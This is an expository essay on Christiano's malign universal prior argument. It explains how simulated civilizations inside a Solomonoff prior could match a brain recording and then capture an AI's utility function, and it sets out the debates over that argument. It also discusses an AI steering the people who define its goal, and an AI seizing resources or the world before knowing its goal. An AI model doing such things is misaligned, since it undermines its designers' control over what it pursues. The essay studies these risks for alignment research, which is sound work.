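# Acausal Competition Between Hypotheses for a Utility Function Chosen by a Universal Prior

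## The universal prior and the agents inside its hypotheses

A universal prior is a probability distribution over all computer programs, each taken as a possible explanation of some data, with most of the weight on short programs. Suppose somebody uses one to choose the goal of a powerful decision-maker, as the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2012. Some programs in the prior simulate whole universes, and some of those universes may contain agents who understand the arrangement and want it to select their own goals. Could they succeed, and what happens if several such groups try at once without being able to communicate?

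Ray Solomonoff published the universal prior in 1964, long before this worry arose, as a theory of how to predict from observed data. In Bayesian statistics, a reasoner starts with probabilities for all the hypotheses (the prior) and revises them as data come in. That leaves open where the first probabilities should come from. Solomonoff made simple hypotheses more probable than complicated ones, and measured simplicity by the length of a computer program.

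### Weights and conditioning

Write the data as a string of 0s and 1s and call it x. Fix a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program that any other computer can run. The prior probability of x is then

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Each such program is a hypothesis about where the data came from. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives a rough way to picture the formula: feed the machine random bits in place of a program, and M(x) is about the chance that it prints x. (The sum leaves out programs that merely add unused bits to one already counted. Otherwise the total could exceed 1.) Some authors average over probability distributions instead of programs, which allows for hypotheses with chance in them; according to *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*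 (2026), the two versions agree up to a constant factor.

The random-bit picture also explains why one extra bit of length halves a program's weight. A 20-bit program comes up if 20 coin tosses all fall the right way, and a 21-bit program needs one more toss to go right. Ten extra bits cut the weight by a factor of about a thousand, and a hundred extra bits by a factor of more than 10^30.

Conditioning on data means throwing out the programs whose output does not match the data and rescaling the rest so that their shares add up to 100%. The toy case below uses invented numbers and has only three programs.

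| Program | Length | Output begins | Weight | Share before data | Share after 0101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 000000 | 1/4 | 61.5% | 0% |
| B | 3 bits | 010101 | 1/8 | 30.8% | 80% |
| C | 5 bits | 010111 | 1/32 | 7.7% | 20% |

The first observed bit, 0, fits all three programs, so their relative weights stay the same. The second, 1, eliminates A, which had the most weight until then. B and C both fit everything through 0101, so M(0101) = 1/8 + 1/32 = 5/32, and B's share is 1/8 divided by 5/32, or 80%. B outputs 0 next and C outputs 1, so the prior gives 0 a probability of 80%.

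B had four times the weight of C before the data arrived, and it still does. No amount of data can change the ratio between two programs' weights until their outputs differ, and until then the ratio depends only on the difference in their lengths. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) includes a general bound of this kind for programs that print a given string exactly. The probability that the string came from a program at least k bits longer than the shortest one shrinks in proportion to 2^(−k).

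### The choice of machine

All these lengths depend on the machine. A program that takes 3 bits on one machine may take 5 on another, just as a task may take one line in one programming language and ten in another. But the difference is limited, because each machine can run an interpreter for the other. If the first machine's interpreter for the second takes c bits, any program for the second can run on the first with c extra bits, so its weight falls by a factor of at most 2^c.

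Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* illustrates this with an awkward version of Python in which every letter must be typed ten times. The best way to write almost any long program in it is to write the command "exec" once in the awkward style and give it ordinary Python as a quoted string. This adds about forty characters, whether the ordinary Python program is a hundred characters long or a million.

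With enough data, a constant factor is often harmless. If one hypothesis starts 20 bits behind a rival, it catches up after correctly predicting 20 bits that the rival treated as coin tosses. More generally, Neth notes that the predictions of any two universal priors converge as the data grow, except on sequences to which the priors give zero probability. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the number of wrong predictions on a computable sequence is at most a multiple of the length of the shortest program for that sequence, and that changing the machine changes this bound only by a constant. But the bound does not limit which predictions are wrong, and one of them could be the prediction that somebody cares about most.

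With little data, predictions can depend heavily on the choice of machine. If C took 2 bits and B took 5 on a different machine in the toy case, then after the same four observations C would hold 89% of the weight, and the probability that the next bit is 0 would drop from 80% to 11%. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) point out in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that for any short string and any finite continuation, one can pick a machine whose prior predicts that continuation. "Short" here means roughly shorter than the description of the machine, a length that *Algorithmic Data Analytics, Small Data Matters and Correlation versus Causation* (2013) puts in the hundreds to thousands. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest putting background knowledge in front of the data, in the extreme case all of science, so that the string is never short.

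Acting on a universal prior is riskier than predicting with one. Leike and Hutter studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that holds a universal prior over possible environments and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. For any computable policy, even "do nothing", they construct a universal prior that puts nearly all its weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. AIXI then follows the policy unless it already expects very little future reward. As long as it does, it gets no evidence against the false hypothesis, which therefore keeps its weight.

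The constant can be uncomfortably small. If the agent breaks out only when its expected reward (on a scale from 0 to 1) falls below 0.001, the formula makes ordinary programs about ten bits longer on the bad machine than on the good one. The result concerns an agent that learns by acting, so it does not transfer directly to a one-off choice of goal. But it shows that a few bits can matter a lot when no data will ever test the hypothesis they favor.

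Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs should count as unnatural, but there is no accepted definition of a natural machine that could be used to exclude them. They describe Markus Müller's attempt to rank machines by how easily they simulate each other, which failed because the ranking he was looking for does not exist. Averaging over machines does not remove the need to choose. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that placing a second prior over all the universal machines leads to the same class of priors as choosing one machine at the start. The name "universal" is also in dispute. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, contrasts Solomonoff's proposal with what he calls the Bayesian establishment view, on which inductive reasoning is justified only relative to a prior and no prior is universal.

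### Why nobody can compute it

No algorithm can compute M(x). It would have to determine which programs ever print x, but no general method can distinguish a program that will print x after a very long time from one that never will. Vitanyi, Legg and Hutter (2007) call this the main drawback of the theory and note that in practice one can only approximate M(x).

One can in principle approximate M(x) from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, adding 2^(−ℓ(p)) to a running total each time a new program p prints x. The total never falls and it approaches M(x), but no one can tell at any stage how far it is from M(x). Predictions are harder to approximate because the probability of the next bit is one such total divided by another, and that ratio can rise or fall as the search continues.

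Neth argues that this undermines the reassurance about the choice of machine. A usable approximation has to be a computable prior, and Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable prior gives zero probability to some computable sequence. One can build such a sequence by repeatedly computing which bit the prior makes more likely next and writing down the other. Two approximations can give zero probability to different sequences, and then the theorem that universal priors converge doesn't apply to them. The two may keep making different predictions however much data both receive. I see no easy way around this for anyone who wants to use such a prior rather than theorise about it, so most of the reasoning about agents inside the prior concerns the ideal version.

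### Large universes from short programs

The ideal prior penalizes a program's length but not its running time. A program that needs 10^100 steps to print its first bit gets exactly the same weight as one of equal length that prints it immediately. The prior's hypotheses can therefore include programs that simulate entire universes.

Xu asks how a program might predict what a certain person will type next. It could simulate the person and the room, the whole Earth, or the universe from its beginning, and then read off the typing. A program that simulates more may well be shorter, since the initial state of the universe is probably simpler to describe than the present state of the Earth. But a program that simulates everything needs more bits to specify where in the universe the typing is. Xu's fourth option is a program that simulates another universe, whose inhabitants have their own reasons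 for simulating this one.

Xu uses Conway's Game of Life to show how short a program for a universe can be. The game is a grid of cells that are each either live or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell becomes live if it has exactly three. These rules are the universe's only laws of physics. Programmers competing to write the shortest code have implemented the game in 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern, which is enough to specify any arrangement of an 8-by-8 block, and 2 bytes for an output channel, the rule by which the program reads a string of bits out of the universe it simulates, for example by reporting the state of one particular cell at regular intervals. With the 6-byte version, the total is about 16 bytes. Xu's range for a universe that gives rise to agents is 10 to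 1,000 bytes.

The weak part of that estimate is the starting pattern. Xu mentions that a ten-cell pattern can grow without limit and that in HighLife, a close relative of the Game of Life, a twelve-cell pattern copies itself. Neither pattern is close to being alive, let alone thinking, and Xu presents the 8-by-8 block as a guess. Evolution needs copying with variation, and a great deal of space and time. Using more space and time doesn't lower a program's weight under the prior, but it is unknown whether any pattern that small would start the process. The upper end of Xu's range, 1,000 bytes, leaves much more room for a starting pattern but gives the program a much lower weight. By simple arithmetic, a 16-byte program has a weight of 2^−128, or about 3 × 10^−39, while a 1,000-byte program has a weight of 2^−8000. Both weights are tiny, but so is the weight of every program that fits a long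 and detailed record. After conditioning on that record, a program's weight matters only relative to the weights of the other programs that fit it.

A program's code determines its output even if nobody runs the program. If the calculation that leads to the output includes agents making choices, those choices help determine the output too.

### Agents, goals and influence without contact

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Under uncertainty, an agent with a utility function picks the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Offered either a 30% chance of an outcome worth 10 (and otherwise nothing) or a certain outcome worth 2, it takes the gamble, because 0.3 × 10 is 3. Choosing an agent's utility function therefore determines what it will try to bring about.

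In this literature, a consequentialist is any agent that acts to bring about the outcomes it prefers, not necessarily one that follows a consequentialist ethical theory. Its preferences may be selfish, benevolent or concerned only with prime numbers. Xu expects such agents to appear in many simple universes, since evolution is a simple process, and to gain control over their surroundings over time. A consequentialist hypothesis is a program that simulates a universe whose inhabitants deliberately shape the program's output. The intended hypothesis is the program that the designers hoped the prior would favour, such as a faithful model of a particular person.

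The inhabitants of a simulated universe can't send a signal to the world where somebody is consulting the prior. Any influence they have there is acausal, meaning it works without physical contact, because one party reasons about the other or simulates it. For example, two friends lose each other in a crowded market when their phones are dead. Each asks where the other would go, both think of the fountain where they had coffee that morning, and they meet there. If one of them were the sort of person who always heads back to the car, the other would go to the car instead. Each friend's habits affect where the other goes, even though they can't communicate while separated.

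The friends have known each other for years, whereas a simulated civilization would have to work out from first principles who might be using a universal prior, on what machine and for which decision. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* calls the universe where somebody predicts with the prior Predictoria, and the simple universe whose inhabitants hope to influence it Adversaria. Those inhabitants have to predict Predictoria well enough to know which output would serve their ends. The predictor also has to give weight to the program that contains Adversaria, which happens automatically when it uses the prior. Adversaria's inhabitants can't influence Predictoria this way if nobody there ever bases a decision on such a prior, or on an approximation that still includes that program.

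## How a universal prior could select a utility function

Nobody can write down everything that people value, and an AI that maximized an incomplete list might sacrifice whatever the list left out. One response, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called indirect normativity, is to describe a way of finding the values later. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of specifying an AI's values as whatever a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Similarly, Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a possible world as how good the writer would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection.

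That is still a sentence of English, and an AI can't maximize it until someone specifies the process of reflection. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to specify it mathematically. As far as he knew, the result was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it was an adequate solution to the AI control problem, the problem of getting a powerful AI to do what its designers want. He told early readers that they wouldn't want to run an AI with these values, but that a precise definition at least let them make precise objections.

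### From a brain recording to a number

The definition combines H, a mathematical description of one particular person's brain, with T, a description of an imaginary computer with unlimited memory and time. The result is a number, U, and the AI's goal is to make U as high as possible.

To get H, the designers first record data from the person's brain, for instance with neuroimaging, and store the recording as a long string of bits. The definition then calls for a brute-force search for simple computer programs that reproduce the recording, using something like the universal prior. The chosen program has to do more than replay the recording, because the next step applies it to situations the person has never been in.

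That next step connects the program to T. The modelled person sits at something like the terminal of a computer that can run any program. T is easy to specify, since a definition of a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) or of the Python language with unlimited memory would do. Christiano expected the person to begin by making a pleasant place to work. They might then create a community to work with, made up of copies of themselves or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. They could take as long as they liked to decide what matters.

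The person might accidentally start an infinite loop, which would freeze the terminal, and they would never give an answer. A time limit of, say, a million years per calculation could prevent this. But Christiano wanted the person to eventually be able to run arbitrarily long calculations, which no fixed limit allows.

Finally, the modelled person outputs a number between 0 and 1, which is U. The person is meant to use T to simulate or reason about the outside world, including the AI, and to base the number on what the AI does there. The AI's choice then influences the number acausally, even though the calculation is fixed and the AI can't causally change it. In effect, the person assigns a number to every course of action open to the AI, so for most purposes one can treat the result as an ordinary utility function.

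Nobody has to run the computation that defines U. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical essay on the proposal, compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is simple to define but infeasible to compute exactly. A mathematician can still estimate it very well, and the hope is that an AI could likewise form sensible beliefs about U.

In *Hazards for formal specifications*, Christiano (2011) had already described a weakness in the search for H. He warned that if the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of a person's behaviour may essentially be that description. The search would then return a universe containing the person, and the designers would learn nothing about the person alone. He also raised the possibility that another agent with far greater resources is simulating the person.

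### An answer that no observation tests

In forecasting, a false hypothesis loses all its weight the first time it outputs a wrong bit, however much it started with. Agents inside it can mislead the forecaster, but they lose their influence by doing so.

*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* considers a computable stand-in for a universal prior, which gives equal weight to all programs of some fixed length and limits how long they may run. Like a universal prior, this stand-in makes only a bounded number of bits' worth of forecasting mistakes compared with any efficient predictor program.

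A utility function can't be tested this way. The data are recordings of a brain in ordinary circumstances, whereas the number comes from the same brain's hypothetical behaviour after centuries at an impossible computer. No one has ever been in that situation, so there is no record to compare the number with. A program can reproduce every bit of the recordings and then output any number, and no later observation will reduce its weight. A mistake bound doesn't help much when only one output matters, because if that output is wrong, the AI will already be acting on it.

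Longer recordings would eliminate programs that model the person badly, but not a program that models the person perfectly until the recording ends. One early reader suggested testing whether the definition passed basic sanity checks under ideal conditions. Such tests might catch an accidental error, but agents who understood the arrangement could give the right answers in every test they could distinguish from the real question.

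The prior's preference for simple programs gives some protection, because a program that changes its behaviour at a certain point usually needs extra code to do so. Suppose that adding the instruction "after the recording, switch to this other goal" to a faithful model of the person takes 30 bits. The altered program then has about a billionth of the faithful model's weight. Arbitrary changes like this are unlikely to matter unless there are very many of them.

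A consequentialist hypothesis avoids that penalty because its program contains no instruction to switch goals. The inhabitants decide to match the recording first and promote their own goals afterwards, and those decisions follow from the laws and starting conditions that the program already specifies. The goals need no extra bits either, since they are whatever the inhabitants happen to want. The program must still specify its universe and its output channel, and the main dispute is whether that makes it longer or shorter than a faithful model of a human brain.

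An innocent model could also go wrong in the hypothetical setting. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* points out that any simplification in a brain model becomes an ethical assumption once the model is used to decide ethical questions. For example, the ability to go hungry may be part of what makes people sympathize with others, so a model that leaves out hunger because it makes people less charitable might also lose some of that sympathy. Models with and without hunger might fit a recording of a few hours or weeks about equally well, but several hundred years of reflection could produce quite different conclusions in each.

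### Averaging the hypotheses or choosing one

Many programs will fit any finite recording, so the definition also has to say how their answers combine. Under the mixture rule, the AI uses the average of all the hypotheses' utility functions, each multiplied by its weight:

U(a) = Σ w_i U_i(a).

Here a is a course of action, w_i is the weight of hypothesis i after conditioning on the data, and U_i(a) is the number that hypothesis i assigns to a. Under the single-hypothesis rule, the AI uses only the utility function of the hypothesis with the greatest weight.

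The two rules can lead to very different behaviour, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that only the intended hypothesis and one consequentialist rival have noticeable weight, and the AI can choose between three plans.

| Plan | Intended hypothesis's rating | Rival's rating | Average at 60% and 40% | Average at 49% and 51% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the intended goal | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
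| Serve the rival's goal | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Compromise | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.76 | 0.749 |

If the intended hypothesis has 60% of the weight, the single-hypothesis rule uses only that hypothesis, and the outcome is the best possible for the designers. If it has 49%, the rule uses only the rival, and the outcome is the worst possible for them. The mixture rule selects the compromise in both cases.

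But maximizing the weighted average doesn't guarantee every hypothesis a share. If the compromise scored only 0.5 under each of the two hypotheses, its average would be 0.5 whatever their weights, and the AI would do better by giving everything to the hypothesis with more weight. How much the lower-weight hypothesis gets depends on both its weight and whether there are plans that score well under both.

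Under the mixture rule, restricting outputs to between 0 and 1 also limits each hypothesis's influence. A hypothesis with 1% of the weight can change any plan's average by at most 0.01. If programs could output any number, that same hypothesis could outweigh all the others by multiplying its ratings by a million.

A drawback of the single-hypothesis rule is that it can select a rival program even when programs that model the person faithfully hold most of the weight. Each hypothesis is one program, and there may be many slightly different faithful ones. Together they might hold 60% of the weight without any of them holding more than 5%, so a single rival with 10% would win. Under the mixture rule, the faithful programs' weights add up, as long as they give roughly the same ratings.

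Capture means that a consequentialist hypothesis gains enough weight to wholly or partly determine the utility function. Capture is all or nothing under the single-hypothesis rule but can be partial under the mixture rule.

Later proposals in the same tradition also involve a choice between a single hypothesis and a mixture. In QACI (question-answer counterfactual intervals), the AI's goal depends on what answer its user would have given to a different question. In one informal version, an ideal reasoner gives its best guess about the user, which sounds like the single-hypothesis rule. The mathematics in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal* uses a distribution that favours simple objects but gives every object a nonzero weight. Such a distribution can supply the weights for a mixture, in which no rival hypothesis is excluded merely for being complicated.

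### Could the AI steer the person?

In a 2012 online discussion of the proposal, one reader noticed that acausal influence might also work in the AI's favour. The AI wants U to be high. The modelled people base U on their reasoning about the AI, so how it would respond to different goals could affect which goal they choose. If they predict that the AI will cooperate if given an easy goal and make trouble if given a hard one, they might settle for the easy one. On reflection, the reader thought this problem counted against indirect normativity in general, whatever kind of object the person was supposed to output.

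*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a more familiar version of the problem. An AI that learns its values by asking people questions can influence the answers by choosing whom to ask, waiting until they are tired, or asking leading questions. The designers in Christiano's proposal make their recording in advance, which removes most of these opportunities. The AI would have to rely on what the modelled people predict about it.

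The reply in the 2012 discussion was that the modelled people don't have to listen to the AI outside. The program should produce its output without taking any input from that AI. The people inside should also avoid running a copy of it, but this adds no new problem, because they already need to avoid running any other dangerous AI on their unlimited computer.

Christiano accepted the precaution only as a temporary measure. He answered that the people inside will let the AI in once they are capable enough, because they control it by reasoning about it. Another participant said that the AI is supposed to influence the number but should not be able to influence the researchers who decide how to calculate it. But the researchers might eventually drop that distinction too, if they learned enough theory to do so safely.

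So the reply works if the modelled people learn how to reason safely about a powerful agent before they start reasoning about one. With unlimited time they might well manage this, but the definition doesn't require that order. The 2013 forum post *An argument against indirect normativity* raised a related worry about blackmail.

One reader described the proposal as a kind of trade. The AI has power in the real world but cares only about a number in a hypothetical world. The modelled people who choose that number care about the real world but have no power there, so the AI improves the real world in exchange for a high number. But the trade would work just as well if a simulated civilization with no interest in human welfare chose the number, and the AI would then serve that civilization instead.

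### Could the AI understand its goal?

An AI that had no idea what U was would have no reason to treat people well. Christiano argued in his essay that the AI could have well-founded beliefs about U without knowing its exact form. Humans can work out that a person's considered judgment would probably condemn torture. If the AI can do any reasoning that humans can, it can work this out too.

A reader answered with a thought experiment in which the brain recording is replaced by its cryptographic hash, a short string that is easy to calculate from the recording but infeasible to reverse. The definition now begins by recovering the recording through brute force, trying every possible recording until one gives the right hash. If the hash is long enough to rule out coincidences, H and U stay the same. Humans who know where the hash came from can still say that U probably condemns torture, but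 an AI with only the formal definition can't say so unless it can break the hash.

Christiano suggested that the AI could borrow people's knowledge in that case. It would only have to recognize that humans are good at predicting other humans, and then it could imitate their reasoning or ask them. The reader objected that the AI would need a usable model of a human before it could imitate human reasoning. The reader also found it unclear what the AI would ask, or how anyone would answer, when nobody could express a concept like torture in the AI's formal terms.

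The thought experiment shows that a definition can completely determine a goal and still leave the AI with no useful information about it. It is less clear whether this happens with an ordinary, unhashed recording. The reader admitted to having no strong argument that it does, only the intuition that an AI's initial computing power would be too small. When later asked about the 2012 version, Christiano said one basic concern was that an AI able to acquire power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition.

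If so, the AI wouldn't know about the agents inside the prior either, and they would have no influence on it while that lasted. That isn't very comforting, because an AI that doesn't yet know what it wants still has reason to gather resources useful for almost any goal, and evaluating U might take a great many. Some participants worried that it would destroy the present world before it found out what the modelled person wanted. Another replied that an AI clever enough to take over the world for the sake of its hypothetical goal could probably also work out that it should do so without destroying anything.

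### Separating values from mistakes

The person could also produce a bad goal even if no rival interfered. Early readers pointed out that someone with unlimited computing power could create a perfectly attractive companion and never answer the question, or could change so much over the centuries that their answer no longer reflected their original values. They might also turn selfish and direct the AI to look after the simulated people rather than the biological ones. Christiano noted that a person who realized they were in a hypothetical situation might change their mind about the moral importance of hypothetical people.

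Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that simplicity can't be relied on to find the right combination of goals and decision-making to explain a person's behavior. This is a problem for the seemingly simpler method of leaving out the hypothetical setting and using the prior on utility functions directly. That method collects a record of what the person does and looks for the simplest combination that explains it.

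A person's behaviour can be described as the result of a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions, mistakes included. The behaviour π, which covers what the person would do in every situation, is then p(R). Somebody who sleeps through the alarm and misses the 8 o'clock train might have an ordinary goal, such as catching the train, and an unreliable planner. The same behaviour also fits a perfect planner with the goal of missing the train, or a planner that always does the worst possible thing for its goal, combined with an intense desire not to be in bed.

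Observing more behaviour doesn't help, because we can explain any behaviour with a pair of this kind, by saying that the person plans perfectly and wants to do exactly what they do. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule this one out either. For any pair (p, R) that explains the behaviour, including the correct one, a short program can apply p to R and produce π, so the shortest description of π is at most a few bits longer than that of the correct pair. Turning π into the pair "plans perfectly, wants to do exactly π" takes only a few more bits. The absurd explanation is therefore at most a fixed number of bits longer than the correct one. Armstrong and Mindermann expected the correct explanation to be longer than the absurd one, because it must also specify which of the person's actions are mistakes.

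Every explanation also has a counterpart that reverses the sign of the reward and adds an instruction for the planner to reverse it back before planning. The counterpart produces the same behaviour and its description is only a few bits longer, but an AI that adopted the reversed reward would work against everything the person wanted.

This can happen without hostile agents and even with plenty of data. To separate values from mistakes, the designers have to add assumptions that don't come from the person's behaviour. Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, a later proposal, does this in trying to infer mathematically who the user is and what their utility function is. Christiano's definition instead relies on finding a program that behaves like the person, including their mistakes, and on the modelled person noticing those mistakes while reflecting. The person would have as much time as they needed, provided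 that the program contains a model of them and continues to follow it after the recording ends.

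## How a simulated civilization could gain weight in the prior

Programs other than a faithful model of the person can also reproduce the recording. In a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, Christiano argued that when somebody uses the prior for an important decision, the largest part of its weight probably belongs to consequentialist hypotheses. His example was an AI that predicts camera readings, but the argument applies equally to a brain recording. *Malign Prior Arguments*, by abramdemski, lists later posts that restate or dispute the argument, including posts by Mark Xu, X4vier, nostalgebraist and Cole Wyeth.

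The argument runs as follows:

1. Some short programs simulate universes in which intelligent life develops and spreads.
2. Some of the resulting civilizations work out the laws and starting conditions of their universe, see that a short program could produce it, and decide to influence the prior.
3. They guess how a program could most simply read bits out of their universe, and take control of the places it would read.
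4. They look for important decisions that somebody elsewhere bases on a universal prior, and write out the data that the decision-maker has observed. Programs that read the right places then fit the data and keep their weight.
5. Once the data run out, they write whatever serves their own goals.

One such universe is enough, as Xu points out, provided that its program is short compared with the others that fit the data.

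### Would any civilization take part?

A civilization adds nothing to the program's length if it develops from the laws and starting conditions. Christiano guessed that Turing machines with only two to four states could produce universes hospitable to life. This guess has the same weakness as Xu's estimate for the Game of Life, because nobody has shown that life would develop in such a simple universe.

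It is hard to predict what the inhabitants would do, but Christiano thought one could set a lower bound on the probability that they try to influence the prior, because a civilization with a plausible motive for doing something has a non-negligible chance of doing it. Suppose that only one civilization in 1,000 tries. A consequentialist hypothesis then needs about 10 extra bits to pick out that civilization's universe from 1,000 similar ones. Christiano considered this significant but not huge, and he expected the actual number to be lower.

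A civilization would try to gain weight in the prior so that it could control decisions in other universes. One that cares about human flourishing, for example, might try to bring about more of it wherever someone consults the prior. It could also use fewer resources on average by making the attempt with a probability of only 1% and otherwise spending its resources at home, which would reduce its weight in the prior by just under 7 bits.

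One critic objected that a 1% chance of trying also cuts the benefit to 1%. Someone who finds $100 too much for a pair of shoes gains nothing by paying an expected $1 for a 1% chance of getting them. Christiano replied that influence isn't proportional to weight. A rival with 1,000 times the weight of the intended hypothesis holds 99.9% of the total, and still holds 99.8% after giving up half its weight. But this only helps a civilization with a large lead over everyone else, including other civilizations making the same attempt.

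X4vier suspected that the attempt would take a lot of computation. The civilization would have to simulate all kinds of universes to find the ones it cares about and the places in them where somebody uses the prior. It might also have to simulate its own universe to find its output channels. In return it would get a small influence over somebody's beliefs, when it could have used the same computers to simulate happy copies of its own people. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* replies that the amount of computation needed is fairly fixed, while there are many universes to influence. A civilization in a universe with a lot of computing power might also be able to simulate simpler universes easily.

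Christiano thought a simulated civilization would have a harder time influencing the prior when the data depend on the exact course of history, because simulating that history exactly could take a great deal of computation. He accepted that the true prior, conditioned on real data, might therefore be free of such influence. But that wouldn't protect an AI that only reasons approximately about the prior, since the AI couldn't tell an exact simulation from a slightly wrong one.

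It is also unclear whether the civilization's choice makes any difference. The person consulting the prior reasons about what the civilization's program would output without running it, so the civilization has a reason to act only if that reasoning tracks its choice. Christiano conceded that the argument fails if no civilization treats this connection as a reason to act. He thought the most robust version was one in which the person consulting the prior simulates the early history of some civilizations to check whether they commit to influencing the prior. A commitment then has an ordinary causal effect on what that person concludes. He was less worried about the number of bits than about whether any advanced civilization would be motivated to do this.

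### Guessing the output channel

Christiano expected a civilization that completely understands its physics to write its universe as a program in many formal languages, focus on the languages in which the program is short, and list the simplest ways of reading bits out of the universe. For example, in a grid universe that starts with a single live cell, one very simple rule reports the state of that cell. Xu adds that reporting a cell's state directly is simpler than reporting the opposite state. The civilization could write its message in many of the places that simple rules read. It needs no sign from outside, and it may have to give up only a few small regions of its universe.

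A channel that is easy to control is still useless if its rule takes too many bits to state. Xu's example is a program that simulates our universe and, once an hour from the year 2100, outputs 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise. People could control the output by moving iron around, but the rule is so long that the program has hardly any weight.

Many of the simplest channels begin too early. If a program reports a cell from the first moment, it prints an enormous number of bits before anyone exists to control the cell. The rule therefore has to start late, and specifying a start time takes extra bits. Some very large numbers, such as 10^100, take few bits to specify, and the rule could also begin when a certain pattern first appears at a certain place. The intended hypothesis also has to specify when the recording starts, so only the difference in the number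 of bits matters. But a pointer to a very late time may still be too complicated, a problem that *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* credits Abram Demski with noticing. In that case, only civilizations that develop fairly quickly could take part.

Other channels may be too fast. A rule might read a cell at every tick of the simulated clock, leaving no time to compute what to write there. The civilization could compute the output first and then broadcast it, unless its physics prevents it from controlling a cell that quickly.

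The critic who raised the example of the shoes denied that the inhabitants could learn anything about the channel. A Turing machine could compute the universe on its work tapes and print on a separate output tape, which it can write on but never read. Nothing on the output tape affects the work tapes, so the inhabitants could never find a trace of it by studying their physics. With two work tapes, an input tape and ten internal states, there are 80 situations in which the machine may write a 0, write a 1 or write nothing, giving 3^80 possible output rules. That is more than 10^38 rules, all equally probable. The critic concluded that the inhabitants have no reason to connect any special-looking place in their universe with the output.

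Christiano agreed that they can't know the rule and will probably guess wrong. But a wrong guess does them no harm. Suppose they want a decision-maker who has observed 0101 to expect a 1 next, and they encode 01011 in pulses of light, with one frequency for 0 and another for 1. A program that swaps the two frequencies prints 10100, which doesn't fit the data, so it loses its weight. Any program that still has weight after 0101 reads the message correctly and prints the 1.

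Guessing takes bits, but so does the corresponding part of the intended hypothesis. If our universe ran on the rules of the Game of Life and the data were on a hard drive, a program would need a rule that follows the drive through space and converts the magnetization of its parts into 0s and 1s. A civilization that wanted to make the data easy to read could copy them into the states of a single cell over successive ticks. It could also make copies in many places and formats, so that many different rules would find one. Christiano argued that the channels open to such a civilization must have far more weight than a rule for reading a camera that somebody built without knowing anything about the underlying machine. The only advantage he saw for the camera was that it appears earlier in history, when less is going on, which may make it easier to pick out, but he thought this effect was tiny.

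### The anthropic update

A channel is useful only if the civilization writes the right data on it. X4vier pointed out that selecting the data accounts for nearly all the length of the intended hypothesis, so a rival hypothesis must select it in far fewer bits. According to Christiano, this is possible because the civilization considers only places where somebody uses a universal prior for an important decision. The resulting gain in weight is the anthropic update.

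The civilization can ignore every universe where people use a version of the prior that makes the civilization's program long, because it would have little influence there. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable version. If perhaps one decision in 1,000 is important, the civilization can also ignore the rest. Together, these selections let it give each remaining target a billion to a trillion times as much attention, a gain of about 30 to 40 bits.

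Christiano argued in terms of averages. Let q be the distribution of the data people observe wherever they use the prior for an important decision, with more important decisions weighted more heavily. Averaged over those places with the same weights, no method of prediction gives the observed data a higher log probability than q does. If civilizations write out sequences drawn from q, the logarithm of their share of the prior can therefore only grow on average as data come in, though it need not grow in any particular place.

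Christiano thought it plausible that this share exceeds one in a million or one in a billion to begin with, leaving aside programs that do nothing interesting. Even one in a billion is far more than the weight of a single 100-bit program, which is about 10^−30.

A program could also make the same selection without a civilization, by searching through universes for important decisions that rely on this prior and printing the data behind them. Nobody would then be there to change the output later. The critic thought that such a program might well be shorter than one that relies on a civilization to have the same idea. Christiano answered that the program would have to describe the prior itself, and that in a simple language even an interpreter for that language is much longer than the simplest universes. The critic didn't see why a program that relies on a civilization would avoid this extra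 length, since it too needs a universe in which computers can develop.

A participant in another discussion argued that if predicting something is widely useful, there should be a simple reason, and a program could use that reason to find the data directly. Christiano replied that a camera that some robot relies on is no simpler than any other place on Earth, only more important. If one sequence in a quadrillion is important, a civilization that chooses only among the important ones saves about 50 bits.

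The critic roughly estimated that a consequentialist hypothesis would need 96 bits: 18 for a universe where a civilization emerges, 18 for an output that hasn't started by then, 40 for a correct guess about the channel, 15 for a decision to copy important data and 5 for a decision to deceive somebody later. A program that selects the data directly would need 30. The critic later lowered the 40 to 25, but the consequentialist hypothesis would still need 51 more bits than the direct program.

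But the critic's ranges, 18 to 150 bits for the guess alone and 18 to 100 for the direct program, were wider than this gap. Christiano noted that 20 bits for the two decisions means only one civilization in a million tries, which he found surprisingly low but not totally indefensible. He also thought a conspicuous pattern that a civilization could produce, such as the highest-energy events in its universe, was easier to specify than an important prediction.

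### Simulating someone who uses an uncomputable prior

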